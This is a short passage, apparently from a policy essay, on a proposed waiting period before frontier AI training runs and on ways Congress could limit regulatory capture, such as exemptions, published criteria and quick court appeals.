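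The waiting period would restrain the leading developer first, because that company is most likely to have a much stronger model to use. But it would also slow a rival that could otherwise use a sudden advance to overtake the leader. Congress could reduce the danger of capture by exempting developers far behind the frontier, publishing the criteria for blocking a training run and giving companies a quick court appeal.
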